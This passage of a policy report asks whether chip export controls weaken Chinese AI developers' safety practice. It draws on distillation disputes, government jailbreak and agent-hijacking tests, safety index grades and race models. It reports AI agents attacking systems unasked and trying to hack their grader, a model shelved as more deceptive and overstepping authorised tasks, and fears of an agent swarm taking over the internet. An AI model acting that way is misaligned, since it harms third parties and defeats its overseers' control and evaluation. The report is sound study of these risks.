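A chip shortage is only one possible motive for releasing open weights. Meta released Llama 3 without facing American chip controls. Open weights also attract outside developers and bring attention to a company that few foreigners have heard of. A shortage can even discourage open release, because a company that can serve only a limited number of customers wants each of them to pay well, and that is difficult when rivals sell access to the same model. DeepSeek's caps in November applied to free users,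 which suggests that it was protecting its paid business.

The causal claim is therefore a guess, but it can be tested. If the chip shortage drives open release, developers that get many more chips should start keeping their best models closed, and those that lose access to chips should start releasing theirs openly. A careful study would have to separate the effect of chip supply from changes in government policy and domestic competition.

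*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Any weakness in those models' safeguards can end up in American products, unless the companies that adopt the models add safeguards of their own.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation saves compute because it reuses much of the work that went into a stronger model. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation cannot copy a whole model but can speed up or replace some stages of training. Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

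In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also alleged that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, and in September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

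In September, three US security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", CyberScoop reported.

China rejects the distillation accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that the charges are groundless, that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, and that Washington applies a double standard. In the same newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who considers the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to deny rivals a means of catching up. Beijing has also made its own accusations, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*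 (2026).

The ministry's reply does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about false accounts and broken terms of service. Distillation itself is common, and companies routinely do it to their own models. Some of the American claims are weaker than others. When US officials accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

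How much distillation contributes is also in dispute. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies do it, but that it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Anthropic's numbers fit this view in the case of DeepSeek, the developer best known for efficiency, which accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. But those numbers cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot in post-training. The delay to GLM-5.5 is evidence that distillation contributes more. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which should not have slowed a company that did not need it much.

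It is plausible but unproven that the chip controls encourage distillation. A developer short of compute has more reason to train on the outputs of someone else's model. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that they limit distillation, because doing it on a large scale also takes advanced chips. A shortage may increase the demand for distillation while reducing how much of it a developer can do.

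### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic argues in its post that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities spread without them. The post includes no test of this claim, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter as both a victim and a competitor.

A model learns from the answers its developer collects. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, and answers to such questions contain few refusals. The filters that an American company runs around its model are separate programs, so training on the model's answers doesn't copy them. But a developer that also collected refusals could teach its model to refuse, and even ordinary answers might pass on some of the original model's caution. The outcome probably depends on what the developer chose to copy and what safety training it added afterwards. V3's accounts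 suggest that adding safety training would have been cheap.

A Chinese model trained entirely from scratch would not have American safeguards either, so distillation makes things worse mainly by bringing a capability sooner, before the developer has learned from its own work how to control it. An engineer who has spent a year getting a model to carry out long tasks has probably seen many of the ways it goes wrong, while one who copied the skill by training on a few million of another model's answers may not have.

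By the same reasoning, blocking distillation would give Chinese developers more time to learn, but it would also force them to use more of their own chips to improve capability. They now face that pressure as well as limits on rented computing power. Z.AI's next large model will be an early case to watch, if the company discloses how it tested the model.

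## The safety practice of Chinese AI developers compared with others

Outsiders can check some of the precautions that Chinese AI developers take. Government testers have measured how readily Chinese models help with harmful requests, and a panel of experts has graded the companies that make them. Chinese developers mostly do worse than the leading American ones but not clearly worse than the rest of the industry, so it is hard to attribute their weaker results to the chip controls.

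### Government tests of DeepSeek's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing centre. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and the department also enforces the chip controls. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

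Besides capability, CAISI tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

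These gaps are too wide to be noise, but they don't measure DeepSeek's precautions as a whole. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the tests missed the filter that DeepSeek runs around the model. In the version of its R1 paper published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's safety without the filter as moderate, about level with an older OpenAI model, and as considerably better with the filter on. The first version, from January 2025, had no such safety evaluation.

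One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. A separate figure for it would show how much of the gap comes from publishing weights and how much from weaker training, but NIST's announcement gives only the American models' overall result.

### Tests of newer models

CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models are less informative about safety because they give no results for safeguards against misuse. Its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability, censorship and downloads, and its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026), covers capability and cost. There is therefore no consistent series of safeguard results that would show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot became more careful as chips grew scarcer.

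The fullest recent test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and asked each one plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks the testers tried worked on it.

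GLM-5.2 did much worse when requests did not state a harmful purpose. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in browser software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Z.ai seems to have trained the model to recognise malicious wording better than dangerous tasks.

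CAISI tested the American models with all their makers' filters switched on, and the Chinese models with none added. This is a sensible way to measure what users can get, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters, but a poor way to compare the developers' safety efforts, because Z.ai can't impose filters on copies running on other people's computers. CAISI's results probably also understate how easy open-weight models are to misuse, because its testers relied on prompts and did not remove the safeguards.

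CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached an average of 28.5 steps. But the testers had switched off the American companies' filters to measure the models' full ability, so the results can't show whose safeguards were better.

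The agencies published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released K3. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left little time to fix the safeguards. A company that arranges such tests before release can act on the results while the model is still private.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers precautions that tests of a finished model can't reveal. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including those by outsiders. Current harms covers models' behaviour on safety benchmarks and companies' records of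 incidents. Governance covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI (US) | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta (US) | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
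| Z.ai (China) | D | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI (US) | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. The institute found no mention in the documentation for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max of tests of whether the models could help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, but not as part of a risk assessment. Meta, by comparison, tested its Muse Spark model and concluded that it posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. The company said it had added enough safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

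A company may have run safety tests that it didn't document. Z.ai's answers to the institute's survey describe precautions that readers of its technical papers might not expect. It has a safety centre with more than ten technical staff working on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. It says it can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and has rehearsed for an emergency. It also has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, which it has not published because it considers the solutions too uncertain.

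DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not return the survey. The five companies that returned it hold the top five places in the index, so the index may partly measure willingness to talk to the institute. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

The changes in grades since December 2025 are weak evidence that chip controls made Chinese developers less careful. DeepSeek fell from D to F, but so did xAI, which faces no controls. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators, on incidents and military use, which makes the two editions of its index hard to compare. The earlier edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), already described a clear divide between the top three companies and all the others, both Chinese and American.

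### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by the government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data, disclose more about their models and support research on frontier risks. The commitments don't specify a level of danger at which a company must stop, and there are no penalties for breaking them. One of the index's reviewers dismissed commitments of this kind as generic.

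A stricter pledge has not achieved much more so far. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai joined American and European developers in promising to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks. By mid-2026, neither Z.ai nor Mistral, which signed the same pledge, had published one.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese safety framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It covers misuse for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons, loss of human control, accidents, and harm to society at large. It sets "yellow lines", beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and concluded that none had crossed a red line. Chinese researchers can therefore run such tests with the chips they have. But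 the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company.

Concordia AI also publishes regular reports on AI safety in China, which describe growing research on frontier risks. Much of that research comes from universities and state laboratories, so it is better evidence of national interest in the subject than of what companies do before releasing a model. Concordia's contacts abroad are also growing. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October.

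### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers must follow rules that have no close American equivalent, though most of these rules concern other dangers. Since 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to assess the service's security before launch and file its algorithm with the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Chinese law, companies must also label AI-generated content, record where their training data came from and make models refuse certain requests. Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover and can suspend the service.

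A national standard describes how companies should do the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance, so in practice companies have to follow it.

No binding Chinese national rule requires companies to test for frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular testing and mentions both dangers, but is only guidance. A draft standard in Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities of concern, but requires tests only for cyberattacks. A Shenzhen regulation calls for advance assessment of high-risk AI but doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere.

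The main new national rules of 2026 address harms from chatbots that imitate human companions, but they don't close the gap on frontier risks. The rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they give developers little reason to worry about what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

### Comparing companies instead of years

Comparing Chinese developers' safety practice before and after the chip controls of October 2022 can't show whether the controls made them less careful, because there was hardly any practice to measure beforehand. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls began. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, the year China adopted its rules on generative AI and American companies began to publish safety frameworks. Safety practice has grown in both countries since then, which would hide any harm the controls did.

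Comparing companies that face different limits on chips is more useful. If the controls were the main cause of weak safety practice, companies outside China should do clearly better, and the Chinese companies with the fewest chips should do worst.

The first prediction holds only for the leaders. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 on the index, and the five American ones average 1.78. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between the two countries' averages. xAI runs Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, yet scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Without the top three, the remaining companies outside China (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese ones. This comparison favours China because it excludes the companies that scored best, but it shows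 that a developer can score this badly without facing chip controls.

The evidence also fits the second prediction poorly. Alibaba is one of China's largest cloud companies and has far more computing power than Z.ai, yet their scores are almost identical. The US government has also restricted Z.ai more tightly than most of its rivals, by putting it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 nevertheless resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested.

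Mistral's last place is harder to interpret. The French company can buy any chip it can afford, so a developer can be careless without being under chip controls. But Mistral also has much less computing power than the American leaders. If it is careless because it is short of chips, the controls could be making Chinese developers careless too, by limiting their supply.

### Size, open weights and attitudes

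Chinese developers differ from the American leaders in many ways besides chip supply. Some are much smaller, which may limit their safety work. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and a company of that size would struggle to match the eight safety teams and projects that OpenAI listed in its survey response. Size may also explain the safety practice of DeepSeek and Mistral, but it doesn't explain that of Alibaba or xAI. It will also be a weaker explanation for Z.ai in future, since investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026.

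Open weights explain part of the difference in test results, because the Chinese models ran without filters. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall says the spread of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. A developer can still take precautions before releasing a model. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be better at biological and cyber tasks, to find out how dangerous malicious users could make it, and published the results. Such testing requires some compute and a developer willing to look for these risks.

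Chinese companies may have chosen open weights for reasons unrelated to chips. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee has an interest in presenting China as a threat, but its account is an alternative to the view that a chip shortage drove developers to release their weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects the strongest Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. If he is right, evaluators could soon compare closed Chinese models with closed American ones, with the developers' filters active on both.

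Developers also differ in how seriously they take extreme risks. The index's reviewers criticised Chinese companies for leaving these risks entirely to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". They also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play them down. A developer that doesn't expect its model to cause a catastrophe has little reason to spend a month testing for that risk, however many chips it owns. But leaders' statements are an unreliable guide to what their companies do, since the institute also found gaps between reassuring words and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

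Chinese developers may also face less pressure to win a single race than developers do in the race models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that practical constraints and Beijing's priorities have led them to compete on other kinds of progress. A company trying to sell cheap, adaptable models to factories gains less from rushing out the most powerful system. But it may still do little safety testing because its customers don't ask for it.

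### Who chooses the tests

How far behind Chinese developers appear depends partly on which tests evaluators choose. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's set. CAISI's figure is probably the better one, because CAISI fixed its set in advance and included tests that nobody could have trained on. Both figures measure capability, and no one has made a similar pair of measurements for safety.

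The Commerce Department also has a stake in the results. NIST's announcement quotes the commerce secretary as saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This stake could influence which models CAISI tests and which results it publicises, though it doesn't make the 94% figure wrong.

American and Chinese officials also disagree about what safe behaviour is. NIST faults DeepSeek because its models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, but a Chinese regulator might call the same behaviour compliance. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for such differences by giving its seven reviewers, one of whom works in Beijing, a summary of Chinese law. Still, many of the institute's indicators, such as signing a European code of practice or publishing a whistleblowing policy, reflect what people expect of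 Western companies.

### The case that scarcity crowds out safety

The best argument for blaming scarcity is that no company short of compute scores well on the index. The four highest scorers all have plenty, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral, with much less, all score below 1. If compute were unrelated to the scores, the five compute-rich companies would take all four top places only about 4% of the time. On this view, a company needs plentiful compute to be careful, but having it isn't enough, since xAI has plenty and isn't among the top four.

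The pattern within the index offers some support for the idea that a shortage of compute leads developers to cut safety testing. All four companies with less compute failed on risk assessment, which takes the most testing to do thoroughly. Z.ai and Alibaba did much better on current harms, which ordinary product training does a lot to reduce. A developer that is already late with its next model and rationing its service might well keep the training that customers notice and drop tests whose absence only safety researchers would notice.

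This argument has two weaknesses. The American leaders are also richer, larger and more used to publishing their safety work, so a comparison of only nine companies can't establish which of these advantages matters. And some of the missing tests would be cheap. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, would use at most a billion tokens. At the list price CAISI gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens, that would cost no more than $3,480. Building the simulated network and paying experts to run it would cost much more, but those costs don't depend on chips. Testing a model thoroughly in every dangerous field would take far more compute, but a shortage of chips can hardly explain why a developer publishes no such tests at all.

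A shortage of computing power could still leave developers with less time and attention for safety. Engineers who spend months working around slow chips can't spend those months on safety, and managers who fear falling behind may resent any delay. The index can't rule this out because it doesn't measure how staff spend their time.

### The case that practice follows law and norms

Another explanation is that developers do what their governments, customers and peers expect, whatever their chip supply. Chinese companies do a lot of work on the subjects that Chinese law covers, despite their limited chips. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The difference could come partly from the model's Chinese training text. It is also what one would expect if Moonshot had put its effort into the language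 that regulators check.

American companies' safety practices also seem to respond to law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. As the deadlines under these laws and European ones approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated safety frameworks. Even xAI got a D for its framework, which tied for its highest grade in any area. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and no Chinese law requires them to.

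Chinese companies also do badly on precautions that need no chips, such as publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers. Z.ai and DeepSeek failed on governance, and Alibaba barely passed. These companies' governance results are at least as bad as their results on model behaviour, where compute matters more. If a chip shortage were the main reason for their weak safety practice, they should do better on governance than on model behaviour.

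Law doesn't explain everything either. Mistral is subject to the European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws, and still came last. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before any law required one, which suggests that a company's founders and the researchers it hopes to hire also influence its safety practice. Counting these influences as "norms" makes the reading more convincing but also harder to disprove.

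On current evidence, law and norms explain more of the pattern in Chinese companies' safety practice than chip scarcity does, because they account for both what the companies do and what they neglect. Scarcity may still weaken an already weak record somewhat, but a comparison of nine companies that differ in so many other ways would not show an effect that small.

### Data that would settle the question

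The most useful data would be the money, staff and chip-hours each company devotes to safety each year, alongside the chips it could buy or rent that year. The share of compute devoted to safety would not be enough, because in the model by Jensen and colleagues that share can rise when systems become more dangerous. Researchers would also need to know how long developers tested each AI model, which dangers the tests covered and whether the results delayed a release. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and publishes accounts, but investors would have to press it to report safety spending separately.

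Changes in the controls could serve as an experiment if they affect some Chinese developers more than others. The November rule on rented computing power affects companies that depend on foreign data centres, such as Moonshot, more than those with large stocks of their own chips. If scarcity crowds out safety, the companies that lose the most compute should shorten their safety tests relative to other Chinese developers. If safety practice follows the law, testing should change similarly in both groups and increase when Beijing requires it.

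With only a few companies and a few model releases each year, researchers could detect only a large effect of computing restrictions on safety practice. They would also have to account for companies that delay a model for lack of chips and describe the delay as extra testing. It would help if CAISI or a neutral body regularly ran the same safeguard tests on every major Chinese release, both on the weights alone and through the developer's own service with its filters on.

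Loosening the controls would be just as informative. If some Chinese developers receive large shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips and still publish no tests for dangerous abilities, a chip shortage was probably not the reason.

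## How the leading side uses its advantage

Chip controls could make Chinese developers less careful and still reduce total risk, if American developers used a longer lead to take more time over safety. Supporters of the controls who worry about AI accidents rely heavily on this argument. It assumes that the lead will last long enough for useful safety work and that the leader will use it for that work. American companies and the White House had several chances to use their lead this way in 2026.

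### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) warns that if Chinese models were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

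Some of the race models support this reasoning. In Armstrong's model a wider gap lets the leader be safer, and Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy frees a developer to spend heavily on safety. But safety is only one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting a lead. Much of the paper is about preventing the Chinese government from using AI for repression and military power, and a country that wants a lead for those reasons may be reluctant to give up any of it. Anthropic also competes with the companies that the controls hold back.

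Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar case for years. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, partly by using chip controls. In June, Amodei listed chip controls among policies that keep options open, but said these were not enough. So even on his account, the controls only give the leader a chance to slow down.

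### The call for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that it was time for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

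His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

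Amodei wants to protect the American lead, but neither of his reasons for slowing down concerns China. He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the lead, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. American models lead by six to nine months, so unless China slowed down too, American developers could slow down only partly without risking their lead.

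*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the day the essay appeared, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. Critics called the signatories naive about China and pointed out that the industry could in theory stop the work on its own.

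### The reply that leads are spent on speed

Opponents of the controls doubt that the leader will ever decide it is far enough ahead. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls come from a belief that whoever builds human-level AI first will gain a decisive advantage. A government that believes this will try to extend any lead it has. The essay also argues that the controls block an international safety regime, which could not work without China. It cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

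ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the competition. It notes that Amodei had already published a version of the two-scenario argument in January 2025. If the decisive period keeps moving later, the leading side may never reach the point when it would use its lead.

A bigger problem for the argument is that chip controls don't reduce competition among American companies, which are one another's closest rivals. A company that slows down may lose customers to a domestic competitor long before a Chinese one catches up. Amodei makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, predicting that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting outside human control, and concluding that only legislation can solve this.

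Some insiders say the companies are already racing. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of heading straight for self-improving superintelligence and behaving irresponsibly. This is one person's judgement, but he had worked on training models at both.

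### OpenAI holds back a model

The clearest case of a leading developer slowing down came in late September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

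This precaution required a sacrifice, and precautions of that kind are the hardest to fake. But the reported reason was the model's behaviour, and the lead over China played no visible part. OpenAI was also without a new flagship for about six weeks at most, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A lead of six to nine months easily covers a delay that short, but a much smaller lead would too.

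OpenAI had been less cautious earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The United States was ahead of China both times, so the lead alone can't explain why OpenAI became more careful. The hacking incidents in between seem a likelier explanation.

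### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

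Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Basu and Mascellino connect it to a run of security incidents at American companies, and neither describes it as a way to use the lead over China.

The accord could make the leading side more careful without slowing it down. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. His illustrative scenario assumes very high danger, with racing carrying a 75% risk of catastrophe. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety would lower the risk to about 54%, while a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research would lower it to about 4%. These percentages depend on the assumption of very high danger, but they illustrate why audits can't replace extra time.

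### Trump's refusal to slow down

Trump cited the US lead over China as a reason not to slow down on AI. On 26 September, two days after his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said that people calling for brakes wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He rejected working with China on AI for the same reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Al Jazeera reported both remarks in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

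Three days later he said that the race for superintelligence would have one winner and one loser, and that joint action with China could leak American secrets, according to *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from Anthropic's argument, although it doesn't show that the lead caused the refusal. Trump also compared warnings about AI to hoaxes, and a leader who sees little danger has no reason to use a lead to improve safety, however long it is. The size of the lead probably matters more to people who already take the danger seriously. The companies that endorsed pacing take it seriously, but they need the government's help for much of what they proposed.

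### How long the leader could pause

Even a willing leader can stop only until the laggard catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's November 2026 paper on agreements between countries, estimates how long that would take. The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader. The second gets slower as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. A leader that halts completely therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest. If both kinds of progress run at steady rates, the relation is

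time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is how much faster the follower advances by learning from the leader than by its own research when the leader halts. With u at 4, the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead allows a pause of about a year. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, the same lead would allow only six months.

How long the leader can pause depends a good deal on its compute advantage. Gan's main scenario allows a 12-month pause, but it assumes the follower's own research is as weak as it would be with under 2% of the leader's compute. China has roughly an eighth of America's compute. Gan's results for stronger followers imply that a six-month lead would allow a pause of about eight months at this ratio, compared with 4.4 months if both sides had equal compute.

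Tightening the controls further would add less. For Gan's main scenario, the table shows the longest pause the leader can take and still stay ahead, and the chance of a catastrophe if it spends the whole pause on safety research. Without a pause, the chance is 80%.

| Change to the follower | Longest pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 24% |
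| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 15.2 months | 18% |

The second and third rows represent hardware restrictions. Because research speed in the model depends on the square root of compute, slowing the follower's research by 25% requires removing about 44% of its compute. That gives the leader about six extra weeks. Better protection of American methods, in the last row, gives it about three months.

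The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Capping the leader's monthly risk would slow it mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower could then nearly catch up and have equally dangerous systems, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 80% to 97%. A pause at the start works much better in this scenario.

The low numbers in the table hold only if the danger from both countries ends once one of them finishes. If the follower carries on and its system stays dangerous, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The risk falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, instead of half as fast. So in this version, much of the value of the leader's pause depends on how careful the follower is. Gan treats the follower's safety programme as fixed, so if the controls led Chinese developers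 to do less safety research, the American pause would achieve less than these figures indicate.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also use its advantage to bargain for restraint from the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the UN's nuclear agency, models such a pact. In its model, two states do AI research, and each discovery has some chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race and hurts the loser. Research also causes occasional failures that harm both sides.

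Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader can then be sure of winning, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures. If either side cheats, the pact ends and they go back to competing.

A pact isn't always necessary, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway if ordinary AI advances bring little benefit. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the advances are valuable enough, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. A pact may then hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

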